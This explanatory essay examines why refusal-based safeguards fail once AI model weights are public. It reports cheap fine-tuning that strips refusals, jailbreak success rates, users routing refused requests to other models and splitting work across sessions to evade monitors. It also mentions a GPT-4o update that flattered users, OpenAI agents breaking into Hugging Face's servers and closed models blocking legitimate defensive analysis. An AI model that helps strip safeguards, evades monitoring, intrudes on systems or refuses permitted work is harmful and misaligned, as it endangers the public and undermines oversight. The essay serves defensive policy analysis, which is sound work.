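# Open-weight AI models and the limits of refusal-based safeguards against weapons misuse

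## Refusal training, open weights and the two routes to control

Companies that build large AI models try to keep people from using them to make biological or chemical weapons or to mount cyberattacks, mainly by training each model to refuse such requests and by monitoring how customers use it. Since 2024, Chinese and Western companies have also published capable models that anyone can download, and developers cannot monitor how people use the downloaded copies.

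If someone asks a model on a well-guarded service for help producing a dangerous pathogen, one filter screens the request before the model processes it, the model itself will probably decline because of its training, and another filter screens the output. The request comes from an account, so the developer can log it, ask who the customer is, close the account and tighten the filters. If the same person downloads the model and runs it on a private machine, the copy may well decline too, since its training came with the download. But without the service's filters and logs, the person can keep rephrasing the request, or retrain the copy until it stops declining, without anyone else knowing. A model can be released in both ways only days apart. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, reports that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, opened Kimi K3 to users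 of its own service on July 16, 2026 and published it for download on July 27.

### What a developer publishes

Moonshot published the model's weights, which are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how a model behaves. *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI* (Young, 2026) calls them "the encoded knowledge the model learned during training". Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, whereas users reach a closed model only through a service that its developer controls. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed, lists seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code are free to everyone. Some developers let customers adapt closed models on the developer's servers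 without releasing the weights; the report gives GPT-5 as its example.

Press reports often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also requires the training code and detailed information about the training data. When volunteers tested existing models against *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit laboratories, passed, but Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. This difference matters a lot to an auditor who wants to know where a model's biases came from. It matters much less for weapons misuse, because outsiders with only the weights can still do what the Open Source Initiative calls "superficial fine-tuning", which is enough to undo a refusal.

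Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and it can undo refusal training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text from a collection of trillions of words and word fragments. They then train it on far less material to follow instructions and behave acceptably. This later stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can continue training the model, including training it to comply with the requests it was taught to refuse.

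The filters, monitoring, identity checks and account bans in the example above are service-side safeguards, meaning that the operator runs them outside the weights. A download does not include them unless the developer adds some, and the user can switch those off.

### Willingness and knowledge

Refusal training changes whether a model answers a question when someone simply asks it, but does not remove the model's ability to answer. The weights can still produce the right answer under some wordings of the question or after a little more training.

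The case for distinguishing a model's willingness to help from its knowledge rests partly on how models learn. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. Jain and colleagues (2023) found that later training tends to lay a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in place, and that a small amount of training on a related task brings them back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) builds on that finding by using data filtering, which leaves hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. If someone then removes the model's refusals, there is less hazardous knowledge to recover. The distinction between willingness and knowledge therefore counts against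 refusal training in particular, and other safeguards inside the weights should be assessed separately.

The distinction is also visible in how models behave. For *Guardrails Under Test*, Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. When the stated purpose changed from causing harm to doing research but the technical content stayed the same, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent. The rewording cannot have changed what the models knew. Two models in the sample, whose safety training somebody had deliberately removed, complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

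Those figures come from a pilot test that asked only one question per exchange. A model that complies may still be wrong, and the article notes that removing refusals can make a model perform worse. Open-weight models as a class did not refuse less than closed ones. The two safest models in the test were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. A developer can train refusals into an open-weight model as carefully as into any other, but it cannot stop others from removing them once the weights are released.

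A refusal rate is therefore a weak guide to the risk of a model that is about to become downloadable. A better test measures what the model can do once its refusals are removed, and OpenAI published one in August 2025 for gpt-oss, its first open-weight release since 2019. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and then tested it. It fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company placed below its own "High" level for biological risk. Measuring this ability was the right approach even if one disputes OpenAI's threshold.

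### Two routes, and a law between them

On the first route, developers guard their own models. Each company tests what its model can do, trains it to refuse, runs service-side safeguards and sets out its approach in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. This route can be fast because the developer knows its model best and can change it within days. In April 2025, after outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone. But most of this remains voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a commitment to pause. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, from Tech Policy Press, examines that change.

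On the second route, states accept binding duties under international law to prevent weapons misuse, through instruments such as treaty articles or mandatory Security Council resolutions. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons already contain some of these duties. Unlike software companies, states can license laboratories, control the sale of materials, search premises, prosecute people, and forbid companies on their territory to publish something. At present the two routes are barely connected. Tech Policy Press describes an international body with expertise in weapons but no authority over AI companies, which themselves have no international obligations.

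Governments can also bind developers by law. This approach falls between the two routes because the state enforces the rules, but the rules usually require companies to test and safeguard their own models. Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements. *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, goes further by proposing stricter conditions for releasing open-weight models as they grow more capable.

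National law can reach many users of open-weight models, because most need somewhere to download a large model or a rented server to run it on. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* points out that an American ban could bind Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as well as the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It could not easily bind a developer or a server abroad. The article therefore proposes cooperation with other states, above all China, which leads from the middle position back to the second route.

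### The argument in six premises

The argument that open weights defeat the first route and strengthen the case for the second goes like this:

1. The developer route depends on safeguards that the developer keeps in force.
2. Publishing the weights ends that control.
3. Nothing built into the weights replaces it.
4. Open-weight models are capable enough to matter.
5. Some developer will always release.

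First conclusion: developer safeguards cannot suffice.

6. States can do what developers cannot.

Second conclusion: states should accept binding duties to prevent weapons misuse.

Premises 1 to 3 are technical, premise 4 is empirical, and premises 5 and 6 are political. They need different kinds of evidence, and some are more secure than others.

The developer route depends, almost by definition, on safeguards the developer keeps in force. These safeguards can fail on closed models too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights would leave the deeper weakness in place, because researchers have undone refusals through the paid fine-tuning services of closed models. The objection is fair, but a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect what customers submit and stop selling it, whereas a developer has no service to withdraw once someone has downloaded the weights.

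A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of the copies but keeps some control over who uses them. Bengio and colleagues observe that when a hosting site takes a model down, many casual users will not look for it elsewhere, though a motivated person can still find it. Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote in a joint paper of October 2026 that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable", as reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). A business that offers an open-weight model to its own customers can still filter and monitor its use. For weapons misuse, though, the lack of universal enforcement is what matters, because the person of concern will avoid such a business.

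Premise 3 is the one that new research could overturn, because it is a universal negative and a single good technique would refute it. The relevant property is tamper resistance, meaning how much deliberate modification a safeguard inside the weights withstands before it fails. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any such safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make removal onerous. If they are right, "nothing replaces it" is too blunt, because what matters is how many resources removal takes and who has them.

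Judging whether open-weight models are capable enough to matter requires two separate measurements. The first is capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's ability, which Bengio and colleagues put at less than a year. The second is uplift, how much using a model improves a person's success at a task. A short lag does not establish any uplift. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) grants that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against reading this as evidence of safety. The warning is reasonable, though the absence of such misuse is not evidence of danger either.

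"Some developer will always release" is a forecast about companies and the governments above them. The argument doesn't need "always", because nobody can recall published weights. One release of a sufficiently capable model is enough if it comes before other defences are ready. Moonshot shows how hard the forecast is to assess, because the company limited its model's abilities while still planning to release it. In October 2026 it said that it had removed cyber-related material from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that it did not want its open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability. It also planned to publish those weights by November 4, as the Indian Express reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. A thief could also release weights that no developer chose to publish, but Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public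 case of stolen model weights as of December 2025.

The forecast that some developer will always release is in tension with the premise about states. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists a decision not to release among the strong defences. If states can compel that decision everywhere, the forecast is false. If they cannot, a state is in much the same position as the developer, because neither can recall copies already released. The forecast has to mean that someone will release unless a common rule prevents it.

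After an open-weight model is released, most of the measures available to states apply to things other than the model. For instance, states can require companies that make DNA to order to check what customers are buying. That helps against biological weapons, which somebody must physically produce, but not against cyberattacks, which need only a computer. So the claim that states can do what developers cannot may well hold for biological weapons but fail for cyberattacks.

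International agreement on open-weight models also depends on political will. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of shared research aims, treats managing the risks of these models as an "area of mutual interest" because they cross borders and no single developer can control them. Jack Goldsmith, a governance specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that the United States and China both stand to gain from cooperating on the biological risks. A shared interest makes an agreement possible, but it is weak evidence that rivals will sign one and even weaker evidence that they would keep to it.

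Two steps in the reasoning go beyond the premises. The first is from the claim that safeguards cannot suffice to the claim that they achieve nothing. If the most capable models are closed, their safeguards still delay misuse of those capabilities by roughly as long as open models take to catch up. The second step is from what states can do to what they should do, which requires a judgement about what would be lost. Open weights let poorer countries and small laboratories work with systems they could never afford to train, and let a hospital or a ministry keep its data on its own machines. A duty to stop dangerous releases would have to preserve most of these benefits, or its supporters would have to show that the danger outweighs the loss.

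## Which safeguards remain once the weights are public

Of the common safeguards, only refusal training works without an operator between the user and the model.

| Safeguard | What it needs in order to work | What is left on a privately run copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Weights that nobody has altered | Present at first, but the user can remove it cheaply |
| Input and output filters | An operator who passes every request and answer through them | Nothing, unless the developer supplies filters and the user leaves them on |
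| Usage monitoring | An operator who can see and store what users do | Nothing |
| Identity checks | A point of entry that every user has to pass | At most a check on the first downloader, who can pass the files on |
| Account bans | An account that the user needs for access | Nothing |
| Later patches | A single running version that the developer can replace | A new version that the user may ignore |
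| Withdrawal of the model | Possession of every copy | An end to downloads from sites that cooperate |

Many people use open-weight models without running them themselves. *Guardrails Under Test* points out that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (weights) is too big for anyone's home computer, so most users would reach it through a company that hosts it and can apply its own safeguards. But the article treats size as a logistical problem, which disappears once someone hosts a copy without refusals in a permissive country. Publication therefore ends the developer's control and passes it to whoever runs the copy.

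### How durable refusals are

In an interview published in October 2026, Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, described her team's recent test of several open-weight models. The team found that these models were close in capability to frontier models, the most advanced available, and that removing their safeguards was "actually pretty trivial and low-cost". She thought that many capable actors could obtain such a model and remove its safeguards. Guerra did not name the models, give the cost, or say whether some models' safeguards were harder to remove than others'.

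*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for setting access according to a model's capabilities, cites earlier research in which a team undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that work at that price cut the refusal rate of a model of the same size to roughly one percent, and that researchers have since removed refusals from Kimi K2, a far larger Moonshot model. It also reports that people have stripped refusals from large open-weight systems within days of release, but leaves open whether the newest and largest models would resist the same treatment. Guerra's finding makes such resistance less likely, though the evidence is weaker because she did not say which models her team tested.

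People without the technical skill to remove a model's refusals can download a version from someone who has already done it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the usual search term for models without refusals. The list presumably includes many variants of the same few models, and some will work badly. Other releases have few refusals to remove. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks in a test described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

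Refusals still have some value after the weights are public. Bengio and colleagues note that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and a refusal may stop someone acting on impulse. It is much less likely to stop a person who has spent weeks planning an attack.

### Filters, identity checks, patches and withdrawal

The UK AI Security Institute considers filters worth publishing with the weights, because they prevent accidents, hinder unsophisticated users and give businesses something to build into their products. These benefits depend on users wanting the filters or not knowing how to switch them off.

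A developer can keep using identity checks for a while by delaying full publication. The Institute describes a staged release, in which a developer gives a model to selected users and monitors the results before widening access. During those stages, the developer knows who has the model. Once anyone can download it, an identity check at the original site does not identify people who get copies from someone else.

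Patches have a similar problem. In September 2026 the security company Mindgard got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to abandon its restrictions, in a process that took a week. CBS News reported that Mindgard had told Moonshot and heard nothing back. Moonshot could correct the model on its own service and publish a corrected version for download, but people who already have the old version can keep it. Someone who wants the model's help with a weapon has good reason to do so, even if businesses have good reason to update. Bengio and colleagues make the general point that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update, while the host of a closed model can correct it for everyone.

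The last resort is to withdraw the model. For a closed model this works at once, because every user depends on the developer's servers. For an open-weight model, the UK AI Security Institute expects that halting downloads would slow the spread, and suggests also publishing a safer replacement to make the old model obsolete sooner. A replacement could work well for ordinary users, who tend to move to better models, but it would do little to stop a misuser for whom the old model is good enough.

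### Why monitoring may matter more than refusals

A refusal concerns one request, but monitoring can connect that request to a user, to other requests and sometimes to other users. In biology, these connections often matter more than the wording of any single question. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) argues that the risk from an AI system depends partly on who is using it, their intentions and their access to a laboratory. A model given only a question about a virus has very little information about these factors.

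Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 10, 2026) shows what an operator can learn about how people use its model. It describes five cases of scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm and withholds the names of their institutions and countries.

The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on a virus, which means altering it to give it new or stronger properties. The filter had blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic investigated because the applicants appeared to be civilians and planned to do the work at a military research institute. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.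 The platform disguised the origin of their traffic and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the platform's relays, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with government authorities.

If the scientists had been using a downloaded model and it had refused their request, they could have tried again or removed its safeguards, and neither the developer nor any government would have learned from the attempt that the platform existed.

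In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to two of its weakest, and when Anthropic retired one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, the researcher had to switch to the other. Anthropic judged that the models had given mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis. With open weights, the researcher could have kept using the retired model indefinitely, and could have chosen the most capable model available without being limited by its filters.

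Monitoring also lets a developer see how users got past its other safeguards and repair them. Anthropic says it used its findings from all five cases this way. The same report describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group split the work across many sessions so that no single one revealed the whole project. Better refusals might have stopped more of the individual requests, but somebody had to compare the sessions to see what the group was building.

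A government may need this information more than the developer does. Anthropic argues that AI companies can observe threats that governments and international organisations cannot. Guerra, writing about how to prevent a biological attack, thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state programme, whereas early detection and attribution might. When the user is a state, losing monitoring is therefore probably worse than losing refusals. Losing refusals may be worse when the user is a novice who would have given up at the first one, although the easy availability of stripped models makes such people easier to help and harder to notice.

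### What monitoring missed

Anthropic is reporting on its own performance, and it sells closed models. Outsiders cannot check the cases from which it has removed names. But the report includes enough failures to be useful evidence of both the limits and the benefits of monitoring.

Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, relayed Anthropic's statement that it had disrupted every operation it described. In the section on conventional weapons, Anthropic explains that "disrupted" means it banned every account it could link to the people involved. The operator of the platform in the first biology case regained access within days, and within weeks was using new consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partners that did not retain data, and its developer used Claude to write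 much of the code that sent refused requests to more permissive models.

Ban totals are a poor measure of weapons misuse. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. These figures cover every kind of violation and count accounts rather than people. In one campaign to copy Claude's abilities, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, a single pool contained nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. Bans can also be mistaken, and Anthropic upheld 42,000 of the 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026.

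The other three biology cases show a weakness in filters that monitoring only partly offsets. One customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour, and two other researchers worked on toxins with little interference. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices away from known biological weapons, but this research had plausible medical uses. The company concluded that filters cannot reliably detect a specialist's intentions, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has verified. If that is correct, identity checks will matter more as models improve, but publishing a model's weights removes them too.

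### The objection that closed models fail too

Defenders of open weights can reply that critics blame openness for a weakness that every model shares. The evidence for the weakness is good. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an *International AI Safety Report* update that preceded the 2026 edition, cite a crowd-sourced study that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks using inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. According to developers' own figures, the success rate fell slightly, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Those figures cover models released up to July 2025, and newer ones may do better. Guerra also says that closed models are not free from tampering.

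A second version of the objection concerns paid fine-tuning services. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers compromised the safety training of a closed OpenAI model for less than 20 cents. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* accepts that closed models have this problem but maintains that removing safeguards is far cheaper when the weights are public. The published prices don't support that, since the open-weight figure is $200, but the experiments used different models and can't settle which kind is cheaper to strip. MAIAM's second argument, that removal is irreversible once the weights are public, is much stronger.

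A developer can do less about a failed safeguard once a model's weights are public. If users find a way past the refusals of a closed model, the developer can add a filter, ban the accounts it has identified, restrict the model to verified customers or take it offline. If a customer fine-tunes the refusals away through the developer's service, the altered copy stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can keep filters in front of it or delete it. If somebody removes the refusals from an open-weight model, the developer may never find out. If it does, it can publish a better version and ask hosting sites to remove the altered one, but it cannot stop people from running the altered model.

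These differences matter most when misuse takes time. A person who needs a single answer from a closed model may get it before anyone reacts, and the developer cannot take it back. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group in Yemen had built an offline simulation tool that did not depend on Claude. But developing a weapon usually takes more than one answer. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. A ban at that point cuts off help the user still needs, at least until the user finds another account or model.

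*The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that restrictions can also drive people towards services with less supervision. The platform in Anthropic's first biology case redirected requests to such services when Claude refused them. Where those requests go matters, because Anthropic could warn the other AI companies involved, and a company that runs its own model can act on a warning. But in another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher in China built targeting software with Claude while also running a separate model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the researcher's account, but that would not switch off the other model.

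Closed services can also block legitimate defensive work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, closed models blocked some of Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack because they misclassified the analysis as hacking. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. This helped the defenders because no operator could block their use of the models, but attackers can benefit for the same reason.

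The objection therefore holds against the claims that refusals are secure in closed models and that closing a model is enough to make it safe. The developer of a closed model gives up much of its advantage if it keeps no records or never looks at them. But the objection does not show that openness makes no difference, because a developer that monitors its service can respond to a failure, and publishing the weights removes most of those responses. The premise about the developer route should refer to safeguards that the developer can enforce and repair, since no developer has safeguards that always work.

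Developers that publish weights have to find serious failures before release, while they can still act on them. Few appear to be testing with this in mind. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They found that only one met all four of their proposed standards for evaluating the risks specific to open weights, and that most met none.

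## Safeguards built into the weights themselves

Safeguards that run on a developer's servers do not come with a downloaded model, so this section examines the premise that nothing built into the weights can replace them. A developer can try to make refusals harder to remove, remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model, or avoid teaching the model that knowledge in the first place. In published tests, the third approach has held up much better than the other two, but the best evidence comes from small models and covers only biology.

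### How researchers score tamper resistance

Researchers measure tamper resistance by retraining the protected model on the kind of material the safeguard should keep out, then testing how much of the unwanted ability comes back. The score is the amount of retraining the safeguard withstood, usually in steps or tokens. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model reads a batch of examples, and tokens are the words and word fragments it reads.

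These scores are hard to compare. Casper and colleagues note that some researchers count computing power or effort instead, that the attacker's choice of settings can change the result, and that a safeguard can withstand one kind of tampering and fail against another. Most tests have used only fine-tuning. A score therefore covers only the attacks researchers tried, and a better attack might break the same safeguard sooner.

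Results also depend on who runs the test. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstood thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. These figures are closer than they look because one step usually covers several examples, but a defence that only its inventors have attacked still deserves some suspicion.

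### Refusals and unlearning

Making refusals harder to remove is the least ambitious aim, because the model keeps its hazardous knowledge. In one approach, the developer repeatedly tries to break the safeguard during training and corrects the model when the safeguard fails. So far, each method of this kind has covered only a narrow range of attacks, and someone who has the weights can use one outside that range.

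Unlearning goes further by suppressing knowledge that a model has already acquired. One of the strongest methods, circuit breaking, trains the model so that hazardous material disrupts its internal processing, without affecting how it handles ordinary material. O'Brien and colleagues found that this worked well against people who could only type questions. It works much less well against people who can change the weights, probably because training a model after it has acquired knowledge hides that knowledge more than it erases it.

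The unlearning methods that survive several rounds of retraining tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which gives developers a reason not to use them. Casper and colleagues suggest that running the methods for longer, or during pretraining, might help. They also say that some knowledge may be impossible to remove deeply from a finished model.

Data filtering avoids the problem by removing hazardous material before the model is trained on it. An attacker then has to add the missing knowledge instead of recovering knowledge already in the weights, which should take more training and better material.

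### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering in August 2025 by training language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. As a proxy for weapons knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to test harmless knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge.

Each question on the test has four options, so random guessing should score 25 percent, but a model that always picked the longest answer would have scored 46 percent. Before using the test, the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives.

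The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for a list of specialist terms and passed the roughly 92 percent of pretraining documents with few or no matches. The second used a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, to review the rest so that ordinary biology could stay in. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped everything the word search flagged, including many harmless documents. A milder version used the classifier in the last phase of training and removed about half as many documents from that phase.

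Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The team compared the filtered models with an unfiltered model and with versions of it that had undergone circuit breaking. Some of those versions also had latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave well while the trainer disturbs its internal processing.

Before any tampering, the approaches performed about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on the harder version, where filtered models scored no better than chance. The team saw no loss of general ability from filtering in tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside the filtered area, but warned that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests miss.

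When the team retrained the models on biothreat-related scientific text, the filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the versions protected after training withstood. The team then retrained the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, much as a business might adapt a model to its own documents. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous topics did not change. This second result may matter as much as the first for open-weight models, because many owners will disable a safeguard this fragile without meaning to.

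The team also trained models on false information about the same topics. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough about the style of the subject from the false documents to guess better.

These models were small by current standards, handled only text, had no training in following instructions, and performed worse than other open models of the same size. The team stopped training once the models passed 50 percent on the original WMDP-Bio test. Larger models learn more from each document, so they might pick up more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

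### When the user supplies the documents

A model trained on filtered data can still use information it is given in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A model connected to a search engine could presumably find some such passages on its own.

The team argues that this adds little danger, because a person who can find a document can also read it. That seems too quick, because a novice may find a technical paper but not understand it, and language models are good at explaining difficult papers. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. They suggest the same may be true of models, in which case a filtered model would give less help even with a search engine. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models.

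Circuit breaking helped here by making models worse at using hazardous documents, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination withstood the strongest attack the team tried.

The provider of a closed service could use the same limit to its advantage by training a filtered model and connecting it to a specialist library only for users it has verified. A developer that publishes the weights cannot control what material people give the model.

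### Raising the cost and preventing misuse

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of retraining is not very much in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. Someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues think that retraining on this scale may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the computing required is unlikely to stop anyone.

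The material needed for retraining may be a better barrier. The WMDP datasets and tests, which also cover other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a comparable collection for retraining might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help, and that a truly hazardous one could be even harder to assemble. But nobody knows how good the material has to be, and most of this barrier disappears if a rough collection works nearly as well as a careful one.

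Whether a higher cost prevents misuse depends on who has to pay it. Filtering should work best against a lone novice, who wants the model because he lacks the expertise to assemble the material that was filtered out. A state weapons programme has specialists and money, and needs the model's knowledge less. Organised groups that could hire or recruit one competent person fall between the two. The difference between $200 and tens of thousands of dollars might matter to them, though it would not stop a determined group.

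Relying on the cost of retraining a filtered model has another weakness, because anyone who succeeds can publish the result for others to use without paying that cost. People already share thousands of models without refusals, but removing refusals is cheap and many users want such models for harmless reasons. Far fewer people have a reason to assemble an expensive collection of material on dangerous biology and give away the model trained on it. Filtering is therefore likely to keep knowledge out of public models for longer than refusals stay in place, but this is a guess about motives, and a single exception would prove it wrong.

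### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering works better for some kinds of content than others. O'Brien and colleagues report that models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to retrain, and other researchers found in their tests that such models were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because filtering removes knowledge more effectively than it prevents behaviour. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, but a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request.

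Even within science, the results are mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole field can give lasting protection, but that filtering out a narrow topic does not. They also report that one attempt at filtering for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, which casts doubt on whether the Deep Ignorance result extends to larger models. The failure may have come from how OpenAI filtered rather than from filtering itself, but outsiders can rarely tell because developers seldom publish how much they removed.

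Hacking is a harder case because much of the skill is ordinary programming. A model that never saw a text about cyberattacks could still learn to read code, notice mistakes and write working programs, and a model without those abilities would be useless to programmers. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it also both start with finding it. Casper and colleagues therefore consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without damaging defensive work.

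Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent, the Chinese technology company, says it limited the cybersecurity training of Hy4, released on November 4, 2026, to defensive uses such as finding software flaws and helping to fix them. The company says it left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing systems for weaknesses. Moonshot had announced a similar limit for Kimi K3.1 Pro a month earlier.

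Tencent's description shows how difficult the separation is. Companies test their systems for weaknesses in order to defend them, so the excluded material includes some defensive skill, while the skill of finding flaws, which Tencent kept, is useful to attackers. The filter may still make Hy4 worse at the later stages of an attack. But someone who wanted to restore those skills would start with a model that can already program well and look for flaws, a much better starting point than a model that lacks knowledge of an entire science.

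Tencent's security specialists tested the model and found no sign of a higher risk that it would help users break into software or get around security protections. Sunil and Baptista mention no outside check of these findings. They also do not say that Tencent ran the most important test, retraining the model to see whether the missing ability would return.

Tencent's reassurance about biology rests on Hy4's limited skill. According to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with safeguards against cyber misuse*, the company said that Hy4 has extensive knowledge of biology but is less able than some of the most advanced models to design open-ended experiments. A later version or further training could remove that limit. It gives much less protection than the lack of knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues tried to produce.

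Outsiders should be able to check more of this as Tencent releases the weights. At the launch, Tencent (2026) said it planned to publish Hy4's weights and system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety tests, within days. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026) reports that Tencent released the weights of a related model, Hy4 flash, two weeks after the launch, and that an earlier 770-billion-parameter preview of Hy4 had been open since August 28. If Tencent trained that preview without the same filter, the later filtering protects less than it seems to, because people can still use the preview.

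### Models that design proteins and genomes

Data filtering matters even more for models that work with biological sequences instead of ordinary language. These models learn from protein or DNA sequences, much as a chatbot learns from text, and can predict the effect of a change to a sequence or propose new ones. Chan and colleagues point out that such a model cannot detect its user's intent or refuse a request. Refusal training, the most common safeguard in a chatbot, therefore offers little protection.

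Developers have turned to data exclusion, which means leaving data out of training. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the default safeguard for these models. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed sequences unique to viruses and those on an official list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants.

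Black and colleagues found that further training could partly reverse the exclusion in Evo 2, although the retrained model still performed worse than an existing specialised tool. A recovered ability adds less risk when a better tool is already available. But a specialised tool does one job, and the researchers note that a single retrained genome model might do many jobs that they did not test.

Chan and colleagues conclude that exclusion is not enough by itself. They also review weight locking, which alters a finished model so that standard retraining works less well. Informed attackers still recovered some of the restricted abilities, and the review recommends weight locking only as a supplement. Chan and colleagues think most of the protection for biological models has to come from outside the model, above all from control over who can use it. Publishing the weights gives up that control,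 so open-weight biological models depend most on exclusion and weight locking, which the researchers consider insufficient.

Excluding data on human viruses also makes a model less useful for designing vaccines, and Black and colleagues warn that this could hurt most during an epidemic, when researchers need results quickly. In the Deep Ignorance experiment, leaving out hazardous biology did no measured harm to the language models' other abilities, but a virologist using a genome model may need the knowledge that the developer removed.

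### What remains unsolved

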